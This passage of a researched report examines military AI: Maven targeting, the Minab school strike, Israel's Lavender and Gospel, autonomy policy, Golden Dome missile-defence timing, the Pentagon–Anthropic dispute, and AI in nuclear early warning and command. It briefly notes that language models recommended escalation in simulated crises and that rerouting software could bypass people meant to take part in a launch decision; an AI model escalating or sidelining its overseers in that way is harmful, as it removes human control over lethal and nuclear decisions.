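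Usage figures don't settle the question either. At the peak, Maven's users consumed about 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes). That averages 250,000 for each of its 80,000 users, about as many as someone who writes code with AI uses in a day, according to Breaking Defense. Much of this use could have been for logistics and office work.

Even less is public about the raid in early January 2026 in which US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. According to news reports based on unnamed sources, planners used Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, confirmed on a podcast only that Anthropic had later asked Palantir whether its AI played a part (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). That question started a quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic. No official has described what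 the model did in the operation.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

The building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Satellite images described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show new, separate entrances by early 2016, and Google Earth shows a play area as early as 2017. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, writes that an American analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019. But the analyst's program was not connected to the official target database, a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting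 the entry, so the database still listed the school as a military site.

The Pentagon's investigation began in March. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises what officials told Bloomberg about its findings. They said that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, that the Pentagon had cut the staff who worked on protecting civilians, and that some CENTCOM personnel had relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its deficiencies. After the strike, the company built tools to do some of that checking.

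No public evidence shows that AI chose the school or that Maven malfunctioned, as Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* notes. Unnamed sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said that people were at fault. Semafor adds that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site that the military already knew about. Similar mistakes happened before this technology existed. In 1999, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of flawed intelligence, and the CIA's director later told Congress that the agency's databases had been neglected.

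Still, if Bloomberg's sources are right, AI contributed because people trusted it. Staff who believe that software will catch stale records have less reason to look for them. This problem is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Defense One also infers that Maven let targets move through the process faster than people could validate them. A simpler explanation is that commanders set a pace that would have strained the staff with any software.

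Outsiders can't yet weigh these causes properly. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that Cooper said in May the investigation was near its end, but the Pentagon had not released the report by mid-October. A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate, though this finding is not binding.

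### Minutes per target

Cooper's assurance that humans make every final decision does not establish how much thought each decision gets. One officer working all 24 hours of the first day would have had about 86 seconds to approve each of the 1,000 reported targets.

In practice many people share the work. The last column below is based on a cell of 20 people, as in the Army exercises, each working a 12-hour shift. That gives 14,400 minutes of staff time a day.

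| Period | Targets per day | One approver, day and night | Total staff time per target, cell of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1.4 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Whole campaign (13,000 in 38 days) | 342 | 4.2 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Later pace, upper figure | 500 | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Later pace, lower figure | 300 | 4.8 minutes | 48 minutes |

The staff time has to cover every step, including the intelligence check, the choice of weapon and the legal advice. If five people handle each target in turn, each has about three minutes per target on the first day. At the same pace, a cell of 2,000 people could have spent 24 hours of staff time on each target. CENTCOM has not published how many people approved targets. If 200 people did, the times in the last column would be ten times longer.

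The calculation also assumes that nobody looked at a target before the day of the strike, which is wrong for many of the first day's targets. Officials had been developing targets in Iran for years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which relays The Washington Post. If the same 20 people had spent three weeks on 500 new locations, they would have had about ten hours for each. The time limits apply more strictly to targets that appear during the fighting, such as a launcher that drives out of a tunnel and may leave within the hour.

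A human could therefore have approved every target in Iran, but the arithmetic does not show that the approval was a serious check. Reviewers had years to correct the entry for the school in Minab, which suggests that extra minutes alone would not have been enough. They needed a second source, and Semafor notes that even a simple scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. The cross-check in the House bill on AI weapons applies only to AI-generated targets, so it might not have covered the school, which the reporting suggests was an old, human-made entry.

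### The Israeli systems in Gaza

The best-known case of very short reviews comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group and had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the same sources, the army knew from a sample check that the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time, which would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked if that rate held for the whole list.

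A second system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said it produced 100 targets a day, whereas analysts had once found 50 a year in Gaza.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently. Nobody outside the military has been able to test either account.

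Lavender's output, as the officers described it, is harder to check than that of the publicly known uses of Maven. When a classifier labels a tank in a picture, an analyst can check the label by looking at the picture. Lavender scores a person using patterns in data such as phone use and social contacts, and no image can confirm that score in 20 seconds. In Minab, as far as anyone has shown, software made no inference about the school and only passed on a label that a person had assigned years before.

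### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it last revised, as far as is publicly known, in January 2023. The stated aim of the 2012 original, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, was to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The directive requires designers to leave commanders and operators able to exercise "appropriate" human judgment. Britain and NATO use similarly open wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes NATO's phrase as "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

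Unless the directive exempts an autonomous weapon, senior officials must review it before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review for urgent military need. Horowitz told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Partly for that reason, Human Rights Watch called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

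The public can't tell how strict the reviews are. The Pentagon indicated that no weapon had ever been required to go through one. Breaking Defense pointed out that this meant either no program had qualified or those that did had received waivers. A spokesperson later told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. One aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week later to ask how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon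 does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, though it may have issued one without announcing it.

The rewrite could also change what the directive covers. People usually use "autonomous weapon" to mean the drone or missile. A Tomahawk flying to a location that officers chose is not an autonomous weapon, so the Minab strike needed no senior review. Maven also falls outside the definition, because a person orders each strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should also include software that selects targets and directs weapons, because the decision to kill will increasingly happen there. This would cover a future Maven that could order strikes by itself, but not today's version or a headquarters where people approve the software's suggestions after a glance.

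### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While that revision was due, Hegseth announced Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026, a one-year effort to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January, Vincent reported, citing the memo.

The command is meant to bring the scattered drone programs of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines under one headquarters, so that the armed forces can buy unmanned weapons in large numbers, learn from their use and adapt them quickly. Its approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", meaning forcing an enemy to spend more on defence than the attack costs. The Pentagon already has an office for this work, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which started in late 2025 with $225 million. The 2027 budget request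 raised this to roughly $54 billion.

Human approval would be harder to maintain if militaries used drones in large numbers. According to CSIS, a single FPV drone strike in Ukraine now takes three to six people, so launching a thousand drones at once would require several thousand people or much more autonomy. CSIS also considers Maven a poor fit for directing so many drones, because Palantir built it for intelligence and targeting rather than for coordinating thousands of aircraft in real time.

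The president can create the command on his own authority if he notifies Congress, but the Senate would need to confirm its commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require a new law, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with more limited purchasing powers. Support in the House looked doubtful in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

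## Missile defence and the argument from speed

Missile defence is the strongest case for taking people out of a firing decision, because the attacker determines how much time the crew has to respond. Commanders who plan strikes, by contrast, can slow down if they accept hitting fewer targets.

### The seconds in an interception

An interception has six steps. Satellites or radars detect the launch, and computers then track the missile until they can predict its path. The defence has to tell the warhead from any decoys, assign an interceptor that can reach it, and fire. Finally, it checks whether the interceptor hit and, if there is time, fires again.

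The time available depends on where the missile is in its flight. The durations below come from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), except for the 30 seconds in the last row, which Frederick Lamb, the physicist who chaired the society's study, gives in *The Golden Dome Proposal* (2026).

| Phase of an ICBM's flight | Duration | Main difficulty for the defence |
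|---|---|---|
| Boost: the engines are burning | 180 to 300 seconds | Reaching the missile in time |
| Midcourse: the warhead coasts through space | 1,200 to 1,800 seconds | Telling the warhead from decoys |
| Terminal: the warhead falls through the atmosphere | About 30 seconds, and less than 60 | Having an interceptor close enough |

Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, breaks down the boost phase of a solid-fuel missile that burns for three minutes:

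- At 30 seconds, satellites can reliably detect the missile.
- At 45 seconds, after 15 seconds of tracking, computers can make a first estimate of where an interceptor could meet it.
- At 75 seconds, the defence fires, if it has allowed 30 seconds for a decision.
- At 175 seconds, the interceptor must hit. Any later, and the warhead will already be fast enough to reach its target.

The interceptor therefore has 100 seconds to fly, or 130 if the defence fires at the first opportunity, and there is no time for a second attempt.

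Midcourse defence allows much more time but has to tell warheads from decoys. Space has no air to slow a light balloon, so the balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can also put the real warhead inside a balloon. In the terminal phase the atmosphere strips away light decoys, but by then the warhead is seconds from its target.

### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025. It would link sensors and interceptors on land, at sea, in the air and in space. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, plans two stages, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. The first, due by 2028, would use mostly existing equipment to deter a limited attack by a "rogue" state or a "decapitation" strike on the country's leaders. The second, due in 2035, would add technology that isn't ready yet.

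Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the first stage of Golden Dome could consist of the existing Ground-based Midcourse Defense, with a few changes, and some shorter-range Patriot and THAAD batteries. The midcourse system has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California.

Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would broadly meet Trump's order. Interceptors in orbit account for about 70 percent of the cost of buying that system, and TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* notes that all 7,800 together could engage only ten targets at once. Guetlein replied that the CBO's estimate was not for the system he is building (Atlantic Council, *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a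 clear objective to succeed*). He has also told lawmakers that he won't put space-based interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable (MeriTalk, *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*). In that case, the Pentagon may never build the part of Golden Dome that would attack missiles in their boost phase.

The program's funding was also unsettled in early December 2026. The administration had requested about $17.5 billion for the 2027 budget year, nearly all of it through a separate bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reported that Senate appropriators proposed $9.4 billion in the regular budget instead in November. Congress had not enacted that proposal, and temporary government funding was due to expire on 11 December (The Vanguard USA, *Senate Bill Gives Space Force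 $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request*, 2026). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reported that Guetlein had warned the effort would likely end without the additional money.

Officials want automation throughout the system. A senior officer at NORAD called for a network that can detect threats and respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Pirate Wires (2026) that AI could help tell a decoy from a missile and choose a weapon to suit the missile's trajectory.

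### Ninety seconds

Michael's main example is a Chinese hypersonic missile that gives the United States 90 seconds to respond. Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and many can manoeuvre. On a podcast quoted in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said a human operator might not be able to identify the target by eye. He argued that an automatic shot would carry little risk because it would happen in space, against something already attacking.

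Comparing the two possible mistakes strengthens the argument further. Firing at a harmless object in empty space wastes an interceptor, while failing to fire at a real warhead may let it destroy a city. The American Physical Society estimates that one explosion over a major city could kill a million people. An operator also has no independent view of the target, because everything on the screen comes from the same sensors and software, so asking for approval within ten seconds would add delay without adding much of a check.

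People also make mistakes under this kind of pressure. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis defence system had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

Allowing more time to decide would also require heavier satellites. Wright calculated the mass needed for a constellation of 2,000 satellites, based on a proposal by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, to intercept a solid-fuel missile during boost. With the satellites spaced evenly along their orbits, each would weigh about 855 kilograms if it fired at 45 seconds and 2,490 kilograms if it fired at 75, because it would have to fly faster to make up the lost time. The 30-second delay would raise the total mass in orbit from about 1,700 tonnes to 5,000.

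But the defence has good reason to wait even if no person is involved. At 45 seconds the sensors have tracked the missile over less than 10 kilometres, which reveals little about its type or destination. By 75 seconds it has travelled about 70 kilometres and its first stage has burned out, so the defence can predict its path much better. Faster software can't supply measurements the sensors haven't made yet. Booz Allen's presenters appeared to argue that AI tracking would let interceptors fire very early. Wright doubts this would work well, since an interceptor fired on a poor estimate needs more fuel to correct its course.

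The 90 seconds probably refers to the window for a single shot. It can't be a hypersonic missile's whole flight from China, because at five times the speed of sound a missile covers only about 150 kilometres in that time. The figure is also close to the 100 seconds that Wright leaves for an interceptor's flight during boost. But the missile has not yet released its decoys in that phase. They matter most in midcourse, when the defence has 20 to 30 minutes. Michael's two reasons for using AI, speed and telling decoys from warheads, therefore apply mostly to different phases.

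Shooting in space can also endanger people on the ground. Wright notes that a hit during boost usually leaves the warhead intact, so it falls short of its target and could still explode where it lands. The defence could also hit the wrong rocket. In his talk *The "Golden Dome"* (2026), Lamb estimated that it would usually take 30 seconds or more after the earliest possible shot to establish that a rocket was an ICBM on an attack path. He warned that heavy automation and short decision times would make mistaken firing more likely. Shooting down a Chinese satellite launch by mistake would be a US attack on China, and would probably kill any astronauts on board.

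Michael's argument is therefore most convincing for terminal defence, where a warhead is already falling towards a known area, and weakest for midcourse defence, where officers have time to confer.

### The question put to Dario Amodei

Michael used a scenario of this kind in contract talks with Anthropic, whose rules barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. He asked whether the company would refuse if missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. The company's answer became a grievance in the wider dispute over contract terms.

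Albergotti (2026) first reported the exchange in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, with sources on both sides. A Washington Post story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, relied on a defence official and treated it as the same meeting, but gave a different date and weapon. Michael gave his own account in March 2026.

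| Account from the Pentagon's side | Date | Weapon | Anthropic's alleged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti | Early December 2025 | Hypersonic missiles | The Pentagon should check with the company during the attack |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | January 2026 | An intercontinental ballistic missile | You could call us and we'd work it out |
| Michael, to Pirate Wires | Not given | A hypersonic barrage, with 90 seconds to act | Perhaps an exception, but call each time |

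An Anthropic spokesperson called the claim that Amodei gave that answer "patently false". The company said every version of its proposed contract language would have let its models support missile defence and similar uses. According to Albergotti, Amodei repeated in a meeting with Hegseth on 24 February that Claude could be used to automate missile defence. Michael told Pirate Wires that 20 people in the room could confirm his account.

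The two sides agree that Anthropic offered an exception for the missile example. On the podcast, Michael recalled its reply as "OK, we'll give you an exception for that", and didn't mention a phone call. They still disagree about whether the exception would have applied automatically or only after a call. Requiring a call would have been absurd with 90 seconds left. The draft contracts would be better evidence on this point than anyone's memory of a meeting.

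Michael also had a broader complaint, which does not depend on who is right about the call. He said he could not predict every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years and negotiate an exception for each one. This is an argument against any supplier's list of exceptions, and missile defence was the most dramatic example.

### Automation without language models

The armed forces have used automated defences for decades. The crew of the US Navy's Aegis system, in service since 1983, can set rules in advance for which kinds of incoming object it may engage, then switch on a mode in which it fires without approval for each shot. Patriot, the Army's air and missile defence system, also has an automatic mode. In early tests of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the interceptor's kill vehicle, the part that strikes the warhead, steered itself to the target once it was close, according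 to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*.

Tracking a missile and assigning an interceptor are calculations for specialised software. As with missile guidance, a language model would be too slow for these calculations and more useful to the engineers beforehand. The Pentagon's 2012 directive already allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases against very fast attacks, so the military didn't need Claude or a new policy for that kind of defence.

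These older systems can also misidentify friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not respond to the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

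The next day, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to him, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. It also found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. With some 60 batteries and 41,000 aircraft sorties, batteries could have detected friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

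Michael's argument assumes that the defence already knows it is shooting at "something that's trying to get you". Patriot got this wrong over Iraq, though Michael could fairly reply that space contains far fewer friendly objects than the sky there did. The people supervising Patriot didn't catch the error, so a nominal human check may be of little use unless the crew has a separate source of information and permission to hold fire.

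### Software that nobody can test

In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he argued that engineers make large programs reliable by using them in real conditions and correcting the faults that appear, which nobody could do for a missile shield without a nuclear war. Programmers could not know what weapons and decoys the Soviet Union would use, and a battle would be over before they could fix anything. Even if the software worked, nobody would have good reason to trust it. Parnas did not think AI would help, because the AI programs of the time relied on rules of thumb that made their behaviour even harder to predict.

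The Eastport Study Group, a panel set up by the program, replied later that year. It agreed that a single tightly coordinated system would be a mistake, but thought the software feasible if designers divided the defence into loosely connected parts that could work alone and be tested separately. Parnas answered that tests of the parts could not establish how they would behave together in a battle. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Labs pointed to the telephone network as a huge system that worked reliably, but engineers could fix faults in the network as they appeared in daily use, and no enemy was trying to make it fail. Other supporters argued that even an imperfect shield would deter an attack by making its result uncertain.

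In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the kind of fault that worried Parnas kept a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from engaging an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Congress's audit office traced the failure to a tiny timing error that grew as the system ran. The battery had been on for about 100 hours, much longer than its designers had expected.

Engineers corrected that fault, and the Army changed Patriot again after 2003. Short-range defences are used in combat often enough to improve in the way Parnas described, but defences against ICBMs are not. The Pentagon has held two Golden Dome tests and called them successful, though the details are classified (AMAC's *Golden Dome Missile Shield Passes First Tests, Targets 2028 Launch*). The American Physical Society concluded that no system developed so far has been shown to work against realistic ICBM threats. Machine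 learning doesn't solve this problem, because an enemy can keep its best decoys secret until a war starts.

### The opponent's ability to retaliate

A missile defence that cannot stop a full attack can still appear to threaten an opponent's second-strike capability, because a first strike would leave fewer missiles to intercept. The system that the CBO estimated would cost $1.2 trillion could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, but a retaliatory strike might be much smaller. In the earlier example of 100 silos, an accurate first strike left six missiles, and a defence able to engage ten at once might stop all six.

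That fear helped produce the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which the United States left in 2002. Russia and China have warned that Golden Dome could set off an arms race, according to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026). They can worry about it without believing that it works today. The American Physical Society notes that a defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but that rivals react to it immediately, for example by building more missiles. Submarines and mobile launchers would also leave an attacker facing many more than six survivors.

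Supporters of missile defence believe it is stabilising. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that defences give leaders time and options in a crisis. A president who expects the capital and the command system to survive a small attack has less reason to retaliate in response to a warning that could be false. This applies especially to Golden Dome's first stage, which is too small to threaten Russia's ability to retaliate.

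Space-based interceptors are harder to present as limited because satellites circle the whole Earth. Wright calculates that a constellation covering all of Iran and China would also cover Russia. Russia would have to plan for what those interceptors could do, even if the United States said they were meant for other countries.

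## Where AI enters nuclear early warning and command

A missile defence that fires by mistake wastes an interceptor or, at worst, destroys another country's rocket, but a mistake in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could convince a president that the country is under attack. NC3 has nevertheless depended on computers since the 1950s, because people can't pick missiles out of raw radar signals fast enough. Governments now have to choose which tasks to give to software that learns from data. Using it to schedule repairs is far less risky than using it to interpret an alarm.

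### Warning

American early-warning radars filtered their cluttered signals automatically from the start. By the 1970s, satellites used software to tell a missile's exhaust from other sources of heat, as Hays recounts in *On the Precipice* (2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists. Much of today's software still follows fixed rules to identify a launch, calculate the trajectory and send the result to human operators to validate. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, explain that planners have favoured systems with reasoning that engineers can follow and verify.

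Machine learning might reduce false alarms. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is probably a missile, Agahi reports. Other proposed tools would compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of known missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a sensor is broken. NORAD's Pathfinder system combines data from more than 300 military, government and commercial sensors. These data used to be kept in separate systems, so operators never saw them all together.

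The number of sensors will keep growing. The Pentagon has long relied on a few large warning satellites, which a former head of STRATCOM called "big, fat, juicy targets". It is adding many smaller ones in several orbits. The existing satellites have passed a strict nuclear certification, but newer networks may supply data without that certification. An alert from a certified satellite might be enough to wake the president. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to data from uncertified networks.

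If early-warning software missed a launch, the warning would be delayed at least until radar detected the missile, and the president would lose some of the few minutes available. If it reported a launch that hadn't happened, officers would begin the sequence that can end in a launch order. Machine-learning software is especially hard to test for either error because nobody has sensor recordings of a real nuclear attack. Engineers have to rely on missile tests, space launches and simulations instead.

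### The false alarms

On 5 October 1960, a new radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. It had picked up echoes from the Moon rising over Norway, according to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, which summarises an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando. The programmers apparently hadn't allowed for the Moon, and a figure like 99.9 percent can only reflect the possibilities that programmers have allowed for.

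The best-known American cases had a different cause. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into NORAD's live warning computers, and screens at several command centres showed a large Soviet attack. Officers held the first of the emergency conferences but stopped short of the one that would have included the president, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip put twos where zeros belonged in the messages NORAD sent out, so a routine report of no missiles could appear as a report of 2 or 200. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the warning was false.

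The sensors worked properly in both cases. The errors arose in the computers and communications links that handled their data, and people found them by asking the sensor sites what they had detected. The Pentagon later issued guidance that calls for confirmation by two independent kinds of sensor, such as radar and infrared.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite reported five incoming American Minuteman missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had instructions to pass such a warning to his superiors as genuine. He decided it was false, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Later accounts attribute the false alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds. Orlando believes Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had followed procedure. That is hard to know, because they could have waited for ground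 radars, which would have shown nothing.

Petrov used his knowledge of how a sensible enemy would start a nuclear war, which wasn't in the satellite data. Software could include a rule based on this knowledge, but the rule would also make a small real attack easier to dismiss, and Petrov himself could not be sure he was right.

### Why a second sensor matters so much

Even a very accurate sensor produces mostly false alarms when the event it looks for is extremely rare. A calculation shows how strong this effect is, using illustrative figures because the real ones are secret.

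Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A warning system detects 99 percent of attacks, and on a day without an attack it has a one in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. Only about 1 percent of alarms would therefore signal a real attack.

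If a second sensor has the same detection and false-alarm rates, and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance that both raise a false alarm on the same day is one in 10,000 times one in 10,000, or one in 100 million. Both would detect a real attack about 98 percent of the time (0.99 × 0.99). Over 100 million days there would be about 98 correct double alarms and one false one, so a double alarm would mean a real attack about 99 percent of the time.

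This gain depends on the errors being independent. If one AI model processes both feeds and makes the same error in each, the second alarm adds no information, and the figure stays near 1 percent. Even a small overlap greatly reduces the gain. The third row of the table assumes that one in every 100 of each sensor's false alarms comes from a fault in shared software and so appears in both feeds.

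| Arrangement | Chance of a false alarm per day | Chance that an alarm means attack |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 1 in 100 million | 99% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | About 1 in a million | 49% |
| Two sensors, all errors shared | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The incidents of 1979 and 1980 were shared errors of this kind, because one set of computers fed false data to several command centres. Software that merges data from many sensors could therefore produce a more accurate picture while weakening the check that separate sensors provide. Designers could avoid this by building a separate model for each type of sensor and letting operators see the unmerged data. That would cost more and lose some of the accuracy gained by combining faint signals early. Requiring two alarms also raises the chance of missing an attack from 1 percent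 to 2.

The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. In a severe crisis, officials might put the chance of an attack that day at one in 1,000. They would then calculate about a 91 percent chance that a single alarm meant a real attack, although the sensor was no better than before. If they had overestimated the danger, they would also be too confident in the alarm.

### Assessment

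After a sensor detects a launch, officers have to work out who fired, at what, and whether more missiles will follow. People do this now in the emergency conferences, using tracks and estimated impact points from software. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts miss. Hays thinks clearer data could leave time for a longer discussion among more people. Agahi points out that a system good at detecting launches may lack the political and military context needed to recognise a threat.

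A general-purpose chatbot may already have caused an error of this sort. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, which relays an interview-based story by another outlet, reports that an AI-assisted intelligence report in spring 2026 wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and that US forces nearly boarded it. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said it looked as if an analyst had used a chatbot to help write the report. The evidence is thin, and the intelligence report did not concern early warning. But a boarding could have started a crisis that made officials more likely to believe a later missile alarm.

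The Soviet Union tried to automate part of this judgement with VRYAN, a KGB computer program that was running by 1979. Its name comes from the Russian initials for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The program estimated how far the Soviet Union had fallen behind the United States, on the theory that a large enough American lead would invite an attack. It combined some 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data to express Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Its designers considered a score of 60 or more safe and one below 40 dangerous. By 1984 the score was about 45. Most of these details come from a secret review that a US presidential advisory board completed in 1990 and the government declassified in 2015.

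Soviet intelligence also told its officers abroad to look for signs of preparation for war, such as lights burning late in government offices or drives to collect blood. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, later said his colleagues sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Headquarters then treated those reports as evidence that its fears were justified.

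The program's arithmetic may have been correct, but its data reflected the fears of the people who asked for them. The program also had no way to test its central assumption, that a stronger United States would attack. A modern model could read far more documents and still have both problems. Historians disagree about how close the Soviet leadership came to acting on these fears in 1983, when NATO practised a nuclear release during the Able Archer exercise. Such a forecast is most dangerous when it raises the starting estimate in the base-rate calculation, because officials are then more likely to believe the next false alarm.

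### Planning

STRATCOM calls adapting its prepared strikes during a crisis "adaptive nuclear planning." Conventional software already helps match weapons to targets. Hays suggests that AI could also simulate how an enemy might react to each option and identify options that planners had overlooked. After an attack, it could combine satellite, radar and signals data to estimate which American forces had survived.

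In the late 1980s, DARPA's Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment aimed to use the AI of the time to turn fresh reconnaissance into new nuclear target plans during a war. The Soviet Union had begun to put intercontinental missiles on trucks and trains, so a plan that listed their positions could be out of date within hours. "Survivable" meant that the planning system had to keep working after a nuclear attack. Little is public about how well it performed. Demand for faster planning has outlasted the Cold War because mobile missiles are still difficult to find and plans still take time to write.

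A bad strike plan is harder to spot than a false alarm. Officers can check a reported missile against a second sensor, but no sensor can show whether a proposed strike will end a war or widen it. A president with less than ten minutes to decide is likely to choose from the strike options presented, and some language models have recommended escalation in simulated crises. Hays rates AI-assisted targeting as a medium risk if people review it and a high risk if officers act on an AI-generated strike plan without senior review.

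### Communications, cybersecurity and maintenance

The nuclear command system sends a launch order over several radio and satellite links at once, including very-low-frequency signals that aircraft transmit to submerged submarines through long trailing antennas. AI could detect jamming and move traffic to another link faster than an operator. The Pentagon is designing its next generation of protected satellites, due to replace the current ones by the 2030s, so that it can add such functions later.

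Rerouting software could delay messages if it failed. Hays describes a more unusual danger, that the software might restore communications by a path that bypasses some of the people who are supposed to take part in the decision. This would shift authority in practice without anyone ordering it.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that AI work for NC3 is still progressing in cybersecurity. Old analogue equipment was difficult to hack from a distance, and the digital equipment replacing it gives attackers more ways in. DARPA has worked on software agents that defend networks without waiting for an operator. An enemy could attack these agents too, for example by tampering with their training data. The agents can also make errors without being attacked. An agent that misclassified a real presidential order as an intrusion and blocked it would break the "always" half of the always/never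 rule, although the order would probably get through on another link.

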